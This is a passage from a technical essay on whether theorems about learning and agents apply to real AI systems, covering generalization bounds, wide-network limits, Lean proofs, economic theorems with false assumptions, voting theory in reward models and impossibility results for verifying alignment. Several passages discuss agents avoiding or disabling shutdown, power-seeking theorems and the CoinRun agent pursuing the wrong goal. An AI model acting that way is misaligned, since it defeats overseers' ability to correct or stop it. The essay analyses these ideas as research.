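Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but excluded the largest model because it did not compress properly. The claim in their title, that larger models provably generalize better, depends on how the information in a model is measured. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, the bound's two largest terms do not shrink as models grow. They do shrink when the information a model has learned is estimated from how far its loss during training exceeded its final loss. That estimate gives worse bounds at the sizes tested and would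 give better ones only at roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters. The prediction also assumes that loss keeps falling with scale as it has so far, which has been observed but not proved.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reduces the complexity by counting features in a model's internal activity, of which there are tens of thousands, instead of its parameters. The results, in bits per token, depend on the amount of calibration data:

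| Model | Calibration data | Measured loss | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

The bound for GPT-2 Small is barely informative with the larger set and vacuous with the smaller one.

### A tight bound for a fine-tuned model

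Bounds can be much tighter if they cover only the last stage of training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) took Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and trained it further on problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries whose answers a program can check. The original model exists before this training starts, so it counts as part of the compression scheme, and only the change to it has to be encoded in few bits.

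They kept the change short in three steps:

1. They trained a "teacher" version in the usual way, with many adjustable numbers.
2. They trained a "student" version to imitate the teacher. The student could adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the model, or 3,984 in all.
3. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

The proof allows any search procedure, so the bound depends on the student's size and not the teacher's. In mathematics, where the student's change takes up 7,726 bits and there are 456,285 problems, the simplest bound adds about 0.077. The actual bound is slightly looser because the model's answers are partly random and the researchers estimated its accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems. Across the four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's sampled accuracy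 and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, but the guarantee does not cover the teacher.

The bound also requires that the original model not depend on the problems. Many of the problem collections are public, so Qwen's developers may have included some of them in its earlier training. If they did, the compression scheme would depend on the data, and the proof would not apply as stated.

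A developer who only wants a guarantee can get a better one more easily by testing the network on examples kept out of training. The test involves a single network that does not depend on those examples, so step 1 of the simplest proof is enough. With 10,000 such examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.012, whatever the network's size. In the work on Qwen, the final run of each training phase used at most 12,800 problems, so most of the mathematics collection was not used in those runs. Testing the student on 4,096 problems not used in its training would have given a guarantee within about 2 percentage points of the test result. Bounds based on compression are useful mainly because they help explain why networks generalize.

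### Very wide networks

Another approach is to study networks so wide that the mathematics of training becomes simple. In the standard scaling, the output of a network with one hidden layer of p neurons is the weighted sum of the neurons' values divided by √p. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum is typically about √p in size. Dividing by √p therefore keeps the typical size of the output roughly constant as the width grows.

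Suppose training has to change the output by 1, and the contribution of each of the p neurons shifts by c in the helpful direction. The sum then changes by pc. The output is the sum divided by √p, so it changes by c√p, and c must be 1/√p. Each neuron therefore has to change less in a wider network. Its contribution shifts by 1/100 if there are 10,000 neurons and by 1/1,000 if there are a million.

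When all the changes are tiny, a straight-line approximation is accurate:

output ≈ initial output + sum over parameters of (sensitivity × change)

A parameter's sensitivity is how fast the output changes when that parameter changes, measured at the start of training. For each input, the sensitivities form a list of features that depends only on the random starting parameters. Training changes how much each feature contributes to the output but does not create new features, so if no neuron responds to a cat's ears at the start, none will after training.

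The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity between two inputs by multiplying the output's sensitivities to each parameter at those inputs and adding up the products. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the random initial parameters and stays constant during training. The network then behaves like a kernel method, a learning algorithm that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. If r is the list of errors on the training examples and K is the table of similarities between the training inputs, the errors follow the equation dr/dt = −Kr. They shrink exponentially if K's smallest eigenvalue, which sets the slowest rate, is above zero.

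Sanjeev Arora and colleagues compared this limit with real networks in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019). On CIFAR-10, the kernel version of a convolutional network (a standard design for images) reached about 77 per cent accuracy, a record for a pure kernel method. The ordinary network scored about 6 points higher, even without common aids such as batch normalization. The limit therefore explains much of what such a network does, but not all of it.

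The scaling, not width itself, prevents the network from learning new features. If the output is the sum divided by p instead of √p, a shift of c in every contribution changes the output by only c. To change the output by 1, each contribution then has to shift by about 1 however wide the network is, so the neurons can learn new features. Researchers call this the mean-field limit. Greg Yang and Edward Hu (2021) worked out a scaling for deep networks that preserves feature learning, and a later project used it to choose training settings on a small model and reuse them on a much larger one. Engineers can therefore test a practical prediction from a theorem about infinite width by checking whether the settings work on the larger model.

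Both limits are mathematically correct, but a very wide network learns features in one and not in the other. The theorem's prediction depends on a choice made in setting up the model, as with the different ways of permuting outcomes in Montezuma's Revenge. In this case, researchers can look inside trained networks to see which limit fits better.

### Learning theory in Lean

Parts of this theory now have machine-checked proofs. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) proves in Lean that training a wide enough network with one hidden layer reduces its training error exponentially. The theorem covers smooth neurons, a paired initialization and idealized training in infinitely small steps. It assumes that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is above zero, which is not always true. For example, the eigenvalue is zero if every neuron starts with all its weights at zero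 and there are more training inputs than input dimensions.

The main difficulty is a circular argument. The kernel stays nearly constant if the neurons move little, they move little if the errors shrink quickly, and the errors shrink quickly if the kernel stays nearly constant. The version Zhu first submitted for review assumed the limit on movement. The final version proves it by considering the first moment at which a neuron could move too far and showing that this moment never occurs.

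For 16 training examples with 8 input values each, the theorem requires at least 2.5 × 10^15 neurons. Such a network would have over 20,000 times as many parameters as a trillion-parameter language model. This width is sufficient but not necessary, so narrower networks may behave the same way, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also concerns only training error. Formalization revealed that one step of the usual proof used a looser bound than necessary. A sharper version reduces the width that step requires by a factor of about 36 to 53 for 16 examples, according to Zhu's numerical estimates, but the main theorem does not use it yet.

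Other projects cover generalization bounds. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, report that Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound for finite lists of networks in the proof checker Coq in 2019 and used it to certify small networks. Sonoda and colleagues proved a bound for infinite classes. If all losses lie between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

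largest gap ≤ 2 × Rademacher complexity + b × √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

The largest gap is the maximum difference between average loss on the sample and true average loss for any function in the class. If the class is infinite, the probability that this gap exceeds a given value may be undefined, which textbooks often don't mention. The Lean proof states conditions that avoid this problem, such as losses that vary continuously with the parameters.

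In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) added about 30,000 lines of Lean on sharper tools for generalization bounds and applied them to regression. They planned the proofs, and the AI system Claude wrote them under about 500 hours of supervision. Two Lean libraries, StatsMLlib and FormalSLT, now collect results in this area, and FormalSLT includes PAC-Bayes bounds.

Machine-checking a proof does not by itself make a bound tighter. The simplest bound, even with a machine-checked proof, still adds 15 to the error rate of the million-parameter classifier. Lean also does not check the numbers that go into a bound, such as the training error and the compressed size, which come from running ordinary programs. The formal statement may also fail to match the intended theorem, although learning theory has textbook statements to compare it with.

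### Comparing the prediction with a measurement

A generalization bound gives a number that anyone can compare with a measured test error, which is an advantage over theorems about agents. Such comparisons showed that classical bounds were vacuous for large networks and that some newer ones moved in the wrong direction as data increased. The bounds have also improved, from an added term of 15 to guarantees within about 10 points of the measured error for a model with four billion parameters.

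The power-seeking theorems don't offer a comparable test, because they count permutations of a reward function, and nobody can observe a reward function in a trained network. Thornley's theorems do predict behaviour, but when a network doesn't try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, it is unclear which assumption failed.

A bound below the measured test error would point to a failed assumption or a mistake in the calculation, apart from the small probability δ that the bound fails by chance. A bound above the measured error, which is the usual case, is only weak evidence that the bound captures why the network generalizes. For example, a bound of 50 per cent is consistent with an error of 3 per cent whatever made the error low. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the labels, the data or the network and checking whether the bound rises and falls with the measured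 error.

### Whether deployment resembles the test

All these bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. In the Lean work by Sonoda and colleagues, a single probability distribution μ generates the training sample and defines the true average loss. Independence follows from how they construct the sample, so it does not appear as a separate assumption. Checking the proof does not show whether the inputs users send to a network will follow μ.

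Deployment conditions often differ from training conditions. A bound for the CoinRun agent could have been tight and true for the training levels without covering the levels where researchers had moved the coin. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if deployment differs from training and there are no labelled examples from the new setting. When they used labelled examples from other subjects, the student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the original model's accuracy. They also exclude environments that change between training and deployment, such as live online tools.

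The bound for language models by Finzi and colleagues is narrower still. It applies to predicting a new next token after text from the training set, not to new documents or conversations. They write that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text.

Even if deployment matches the test exactly, a bound limits only the average error. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives an agent a chance to disable its shutdown button, and the agent always takes it. This adds 0.01 percentage points to its error rate, far less than the gap in any of these bounds. About two in three random samples of 4,096 tasks would contain no such task. To bound the error on those tasks alone, developers would need a sample of them that resembles those the agent will face in deployment, and a reliable way to recognize a wrong response.

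## How economists use theorems with false assumptions

Economists have worked for decades with theorems whose assumptions they know to be false. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved from such assumptions that a company's value doesn't depend on how it finances itself, yet real companies pay bankers a great deal for financing advice. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Economists still use both theorems, mainly to find out which assumptions the results depend on.

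### A theorem that debt does not matter

A company can raise money by borrowing at a fixed rate of interest or by selling shares, whose owners get the profit that is left over. Its total value is the market value of its shares plus that of its debt. *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (Modigliani and Miller, 1958) argued that in an idealized market the mix of shares and debt does not affect this total. John Burr Williams had proved the same thing 20 years earlier, according to *Great Moments in Financial Economics* (Rubinstein, 2003), but Modigliani and Miller gave a formal proof by arbitrage, which shows that at any other price someone could make a riskless profit.

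Suppose two companies each earn 100 a year on average. One has no debt, and its shares are worth 1,000. The other owes 500 at 5 per cent, so it pays 25 a year in interest and has 75 left for its shareholders. An investor who owns 10 per cent of the indebted company's shares receives 7.5 a year. She could get the same income in another way:

1. She borrows 50 at 5 per cent, which costs her 2.5 a year.
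2. She adds 50 of her own money and buys 10 per cent of the debt-free company for 100. This pays 10 a year.
3. After interest she has 7.5.

The copy also works when earnings change. If both companies earn 140, her stake in the indebted company pays 10 per cent of 115, or 11.5, and the copy also pays 11.5 (14 − 2.5). Because the copy costs her 50, a 10 per cent stake in the indebted company must cost 50 too. Its shares are therefore worth 500 in total, and adding its debt of 500 makes the company worth 1,000.

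If the market valued the indebted company at 1,100, its shares would cost 600. The investor could sell her stake for 60, build the copy for 50 and keep 10. Other investors would do the same, which would push the share price down. If the market valued the indebted company at 900, someone with 10 per cent of the debt-free company could sell that stake for 100, buy 10 per cent of the indebted company's shares for 40 and lend out 50 at 5 per cent. That investor would still receive 10 a year and have 10 left over.

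### Changing one assumption at a time

The proof assumes that there are no taxes, that trading is free, that investors can borrow as cheaply as companies, and that debt doesn't change what a company earns. Now suppose the government taxes profits at 25 per cent and lets companies deduct interest first.

| | No debt | Debt of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 100 | 100 |
| Interest paid to lenders | 0 | 25 |
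| Tax | 25 | 18.75 |
| Left for shareholders | 75 | 56.25 |
| Total for lenders and shareholders | 75 | 81.25 |

Debt saves 6.25 a year in tax. If the saving is as certain as the interest, investors value it at 6.25/0.05, or 125, which is the tax rate times the debt. If the debt-free company is now worth 750, the indebted one is worth 875.

On this basis every company should borrow as much as it can. Since companies don't, another assumption probably fails too, perhaps the assumption that there are no personal taxes. If lenders pay 25 per cent tax on their interest and shareholders pay no personal tax, the lenders keep 18.75 and the total falls to 75, so debt has no advantage. Miller argued in 1977 that personal taxes could cancel the company's tax saving in this way.

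Another candidate is the cost of bankruptcy, which includes lawyers' fees and customers who leave. Suppose a debt of 500 adds expected costs of 30 in today's money, and a debt of 800 adds 120. The tax savings are 125 and 200, so the net gains are 95 and 80, and the smaller debt is better. Economists can measure legal and administrative costs more easily than the loss of customers. Jerold Warner studied 11 American railway bankruptcies and found that legal and administrative costs came to about 5 per cent of a railway's market value just before it filed.

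Thirty years after the theorem, Miller wrote that he and Modigliani had never claimed that financing is literally irrelevant in the real world. He thought they should have put more emphasis on how showing what doesn't matter also shows what does. Stiglitz (1988), in *Why Financial Structure Matters*, found it ironic that a paper that supposedly let economists ignore financing had made them pay attention to it.

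If financing does affect a company's value, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false, so the assumptions are a list of possible causes. The theorem doesn't show which one is responsible, and an assumption can be false without affecting the value, as when two taxes cancel. The list can also be incomplete, because an informal proof can easily omit a condition. Suppose earnings fall to 15. The indebted company can't pay its interest, and its shareholders get nothing but owe nothing. The investor with the copy receives 1.5 and owes 2.5. The copy is therefore exact only if the company never defaults or the investor's loan has the same protection.

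### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked in 1951 how a group could combine its members' rankings into one. Majority voting is an obvious method, but it can fail with only three voters:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking.

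Arrow proved that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. If there are at least three options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Any rankings:** the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- **Consistency:** the group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
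- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences the group always follows.

A similar theorem holds for rules that only have to choose a winner, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes. A short proof by John Geanakoplos shows that a rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator:

1. Suppose everyone ranks B either first or last. Then the group must do so too. If it instead put B between A and C, with A on top, everyone could move C above A without changing how they rank B. By independence and consistency the group would still put A at least as high as C, but by unanimity it must put C above A.
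2. Start with everyone ranking B last, and move B to the top of one person's ranking at a time. The group ranks B last at the start and first at the end, so one person's move must take B from last to first. Call that person Pat.
3. Now let Pat rank A above B and B above C. Everyone who moved before Pat ranks B first, and everyone after Pat ranks B last. Preferences between A and B are the same as just before Pat's move, so the group ranks A above B. Preferences between B and C are the same as just after it, so the group ranks B above C. It therefore ranks A above C, however the others rank those two. By independence, Pat always decides between A and C.
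4. The same argument with C in the place of B produces someone who always decides between A and B. Pat's move in step 2 changed the group's ranking of A and B, so that person is Pat.

Like the utility theorem, this one has machine-checked proofs. In 2009 Tobias Nipkow published a version in the proof checker Isabelle and Freek Wiedijk published one in Mizar. Any remaining debate is about the conditions, and economists have studied at length what becomes possible without each of them:

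| Condition given up | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| At least three options | Majority vote between two options |
| Any rankings | Majority vote, if preferences are single-peaked |
| Independence | Points for each place in a person's ranking |
| Consistency | Rank A above B only if everyone prefers A, and otherwise call it a tie |
| Unanimity | A fixed ranking that ignores everyone |
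| No dictator | One person decides |

Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Let A, B and C be low, medium and high spending. Cat breaks this pattern because she likes medium least. If she instead ranks the options high, medium, low, a majority prefers medium to each alternative, which removes the cycle.

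The median voter theorem, which Duncan Black published in 1948, generalizes this. If an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences are ordered by their favourite options, the middle voter's favourite, M, beats every other option in a majority vote. Against any higher option, the middle voter and everyone lower in the order vote for M, and together they are a majority. The same argument works against any lower option. Single-peaked preferences are plausible for a level of spending and less so for candidates who differ in several ways, but researchers can check whether people have them by asking for their rankings.

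Without independence, the choice between two options can depend on how people rank a third. Suppose three people rank A, B, C in that order and two rank B, C, A, and each person gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. If the two people then move C to last place, A gets 8 points and B still has 7, so A wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

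### The dispute over unrealistic assumptions

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of false assumptions in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples was the leaves on a tree. The assumption that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as possible is false, but it correctly predicts that leaves grow where the light is best.

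One could defend theorems about optimal agents in the same way, as long as trained networks behave as if they were optimal. But successful predictions support a theory mainly under conditions like those in which it was tested. The CoinRun agent behaved as if it wanted the coin until researchers moved the coin. Friedman pointed out that the formula for a fall in a vacuum works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, so a user has to know where it applies. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki finds Friedman's essay so ambiguous that readers can build several positions from it.

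In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) argues that Friedman's standard doesn't describe how good economic models work. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on an eight-by-eight board with some empty squares. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. The board usually ends up sharply segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay when most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

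At the least, the model is a counterexample to the idea that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice or deliberate policy, and a counterexample doesn't have to resemble any real city. The power-seeking theorems can be used to answer LeCun in this limited way, since they describe agents that avoid shutdown without any human drive for power. Arrow's theorem has a similar use. Sugden notes that it can be read as proof that Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson's earlier theory of welfare was incoherent. That reading doesn't require comparing the theorem with a real electorate.

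Schelling also wanted to explain real cities, which the proof alone cannot do. One could try to make the claim safe by limiting it to cases that meet every condition of the model, where people live on a checkerboard, come in two colours and move by Schelling's rule. Sugden says of the resulting claim, "That is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem." Applying the model to real cities requires an inductive inference. Trying other thresholds or hexagonal cells makes the result more secure, but it only compares models with other models. Sugden thinks the inference to real cities is supported by the model city being credible, meaning that it could exist given what we know about people, much as the characters in a realistic novel could have lived.

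Sugden admits he can offer only a few criteria for credibility. This is a bigger problem for alignment than for economics, because everyone has some experience of people choosing where to live. We have much less experience of agents more capable than ourselves, and a model of one may seem credible only because it resembles a person or a chess program.

George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, Sugden's other main example, shows how to find the assumption that matters. Suppose cars are worth anything from 0 to 2,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and 50% more to buyers. Only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of 1,000, owners sell only cars worth up to 1,000 to them. Those cars are worth 750 on average to buyers, so nobody buys. The same happens at any price, because the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer. If we change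 only the assumption about information, so that owners know as little as buyers, the average car is worth 1,000 to an owner and 1,500 to a buyer, and they can trade at 1,200.

In a passage that Hansen (2016) quotes, Harvard economist Dani Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. Assumptions that aren't critical can stay false. A Cato Institute review of Rodrik's book *Economics Rules* illustrates this with the minimum wage. A higher minimum reduces employment if employers take the going wage as given, but can increase it if they influence wages. For example, a firm has one worker at a wage of 10 and could attract a second only by paying both 12. Each worker produces output worth 13. The firm earns 3 with one worker and 2 with two, so it doesn't hire the second. If the minimum wage is 12, it earns 1 with one worker and 2 with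 two, so it does.

Rodrik (2018) rejects the usual account in which economists test their models, keep the good ones and discard the rest. Both wage models are worth keeping, because each suits some labour markets. The difficulty is choosing which one to use for a given market. Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, describe Rodrik's selection procedure as only roughly outlined and try to formalize it. Rodrik's test for critical assumptions is still the most useful of these ideas for alignment, because a reader can use it to decide what to check.

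### Voting theorems applied to AI training

Arrow's theorem is directly relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences.

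Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that any voting rule for this purpose that meets the other conditions must give all authority to one person. Mishra also applies Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can handle all preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over one matter each, such as a setting that affects only them.

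The conclusion about a dictator is correct, but ordinary reward models avoid it because they don't meet the independence condition. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard methods combine conflicting preferences roughly as the points system does. In the earlier example with five people, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, or 70 per cent on average. If each pair appears equally often in the data, a standard reward model gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. People's opinions of C can therefore determine whether a model learns to give A or B.

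Researchers have also asked how often cycles would occur. If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations give a cycle, or about 6 per cent. With many possible answers, random rankings almost certainly produce at least one cycle, and no single score can then match every majority preference. But random ranking is an assumption, like giving every permutation of a goal equal weight. Real people's rankings aren't random, since people agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish. Researchers can ask the same people to rank several answers and count the cycles.

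One way to handle a cycle is to let the model answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival answer beats the random choice on average. For Ann, Bob and Cat, each answer would get a probability of one third. Another way is to choose which conditions matter most and design the training to meet them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* found that common reward models can violate even unanimity when they score answers by a limited set of features, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) belongs to the same line of work. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats the people who give feedback as a sample from a larger population. It proves generalization bounds for voting rules, along with impossibility theorems similar to Arrow's.

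### Which alignment assumptions researchers can vary

The economists' method worked well for Modigliani and Miller's theorem because the theory predicts the size of each effect, and researchers can observe what happens when governments change tax rates or when some companies go bankrupt. Few alignment assumptions are as easy to study this way.

| Assumption | In the theory | In a trained system |
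|---|---|---|
| The human's error rate in the off-switch game | Changes the value of asking by a known amount | Easy to vary with a simulated overseer |
| Patience in Thornley's Theorem 3 | More patience allows a larger sacrifice | Developers set a discount factor, but the network may not adopt it |
| Complete preferences | Thornley looked for a way out by dropping this condition | Researchers have trained small agents to lack them |
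| Equal weight for all permutations of a goal | The chance of avoiding shutdown can range from 99 to about 1 per cent | Nobody can yet measure the weights |
| Action only on proofs | Weaker forms of trust avoid Löb's theorem | Fails for language models from the start |

The off-switch game comes closest to the tax example. An experimenter could pair an agent with a simulated overseer who errs at a known rate, raise that rate, and record when the agent stops asking the overseer. But one measurement would not be enough, because the effect depends on how confident the agent is. In the tax example the effects add up, since the company saves 6.25 a year and the lenders lose 6.25. John Stuart Mill thought all social causes combine this way. Sugden finds Mill's argument inadequate, and there is no better reason to expect effects to add up in trained networks.

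Experiments can also test a single condition of a theory about choice. *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling* (Sugden, 2023) describes an example. Standard theory assumed that people's preferences don't depend on their starting point, but in surveys, people demanded far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Defenders of the theory replied that the surveys gave no incentive to answer truthfully and that differences in wealth could explain the gap. Sugden and other researchers ran experiments with real incentives and controls for wealth, and the gap remained. Economists then developed models that dropped the assumption about starting points but kept much of the rest of the theory. Researchers could test Thornley's conditions on language models in the same way, using choices that have real consequences for the task.

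The weights on different goals are the hardest case, and the predictions about shutdown depend on them most. Researchers could train many small networks from different random starting points and count how many avoid shutdown. But the count would cover only one kind of training and wouldn't show which goals produced the result, so it would be a poor guide to a larger network trained differently.

Some economists take behaviour that seems to contradict the standard theory and look for extra assumptions, however unrealistic, that make it rational. Sugden sees little or no scientific value in this. A researcher could easily do the same with a network, by observing its behaviour and then choosing a reward function that makes that behaviour optimal. A fairer test would be to infer the reward function from some of the network's choices and use it to predict others, including choices about its shutdown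 button.

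## When impossibility and possibility results carry over to real systems

Economists ask which assumptions a theorem's conclusion depends on. For theorems about AI, it also matters whether they rule something out or show it is possible.

An impossibility result is a proof that nothing in a class has a certain property. It covers a real system if the system belongs to that class and the property is the one people care about. A possibility result is a proof that something in the class has the property, often given by constructing an example. It helps a developer only if she builds that example or something close enough to keep the property. For instance, a proof that no wooden bridge of a certain length can carry 40 tonnes covers every wooden bridge of that length, but a proof that one steel design can carry 40 tonnes doesn't help someone who builds a different steel bridge.

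### When negative results transfer

Some researchers argue that impossibility results carry over especially well because the agents in theorems are stronger than real ones. They reason that if a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power can't do something, a language model surely can't either. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves limits on how quickly people and AI systems can reach agreement even if all are fully rational, and writes that practical settings "can only be harder".

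This argument works under certain conditions. Suppose a lock has 10,000 possible codes and allows 500 guesses. No burglar can be certain of opening it, however clever she is, because the owner may have chosen a code she doesn't try. A forgetful burglar, who sometimes tries the same code twice, can't be certain either. The clever burglar could do everything the forgetful one can, and both want the same thing. But a real burglary may differ from the model in other ways:

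| Difference | Why the theorem no longer settles the matter |
|---|---|
| The burglar can hear the lock click. | She has an option that the model left out. |
| Owners use only dates, such as 2512. | There are 366 such codes, so 500 guesses cover them all. |
| She is content with a 5 per cent chance. | Guessing 500 different codes at random gives her that chance. |

An impossibility result carries over if the problems and the goal stay the same and the real agent's options are a subset of the ideal agent's.

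The argument also assumes that a more capable agent can reach the goal more easily. That assumption fails for leaving a shutdown button alone, because an agent can do that by doing nothing. The argument doesn't apply to Löb's theorem either, because the theorem limits what a consistent reasoner can accept, and a language model that tolerates contradictions can accept more.

### Three impossibility results from computing

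In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about an early kind of neural network. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. It can't learn to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, it would have to meet these conditions:

- If both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t is at least 0.
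- If only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ and w₂ are both above t.
- If both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

The middle condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative. This contradicts the last condition.

A second layer removes the obstacle. One neuron outputs 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and another outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. Subtracting the second neuron's output from the first's gives 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

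Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, extending their study to several layers would be sterile. Their theorems didn't support this guess, which was about a different class of networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which trains networks with many layers.

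In the early 1980s, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved a theorem about computers that must agree on a decision by exchanging messages. Messages can take any length of time, one computer may crash, and all the computers follow fixed rules. The others can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one, so their rules can't reliably determine whether to wait for it. The proof shows that the messages can always arrive in an order that keeps the decision open, so no set of rules guarantees that the computers will ever decide.

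In 1983 Michael Ben-Or got around the theorem by letting undecided computers flip coins. In a simplified version, three computers each flip a coin and stop when all three match, which has a probability of 1/4 per round. After 20 rounds, the probability that they are still undecided is about 0.3 per cent. They could in principle go on forever, but the probability of that is 0. Ben-Or allowed coin flips, which the theorem excludes, and relaxed the goal from reaching a decision with certainty to reaching one with probability 1. Many databases relax the goal differently. Their computers never make conflicting decisions but could, in theory, stall.

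The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, concern average performance over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has studied some yes-or-no examples and must predict three new answers. Averaged over the eight possible sets of answers, every learner gets 1.5 right, whether it follows the patterns it has seen, always predicts yes or predicts the opposite of what those patterns suggest.

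Learning still works because the problems people care about are not an even sample of all possible problems. Fewer than one in 500 long lists of yes-or-no answers have a description even 10 bits shorter than the list, so the average is almost entirely over lists without any pattern. The power-seeking theorems also give every permuted goal equal weight.

### Undecidable problems and expensive ones

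Some recent papers on AI safety rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that resembles the theorem about automated gates. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M without giving it access to any files and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if M halts. An algorithm that could recognize every program that never deletes a file could therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

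Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm works for every program in an infinite set. Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program never deletes a file, or a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

A network with fixed parameters, finite precision and a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs. The problem is therefore decidable, because an algorithm could in principle run the network on each one and inspect the result. For a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs, that takes about a million runs. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, it takes about 10^4,699 runs, which is too many to ever finish.

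Cleverer methods exist, but they have limits too. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties is NP-complete for networks with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can check every such network correctly in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. This result concerns the worst cases in an infinite family, so a particular large network may still be easy to check, especially if its designers aimed for that.

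An AI agent that writes notes to files and reads them back can compute more than a network can in a single pass. If its storage were unlimited, Rice's theorem could apply to it. Real storage is finite, so questions about the agent on a given computer remain decidable, although there are even more cases to check.

### Four papers on the limits of alignment

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) all argue that it is mathematically impossible to fully verify advanced AI. Nayebi's paper is about communication instead.

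| Paper | Class covered by the main theorems | Does a fixed network with finite precision and limited input belong? |
|---|---|---|
| Yao | Policies that can represent any yes-or-no function of m input bits, and ReLU networks with real-number parameters | Yes for the result on cost, as one case among many, but not for the result on real-number parameters |
| Agarwal | ReLU networks of any size, and architectures that can simulate any computer program | Yes for the result on cost, but not for undecidability |
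| Gumbau Mezquita | All Turing machines, or all finite structures | Not for undecidability, though worst-case cost remains |
| Nayebi | All methods by which a group of rational agents can reach agreement | Only as a member of the group, if it updates its beliefs rationally |

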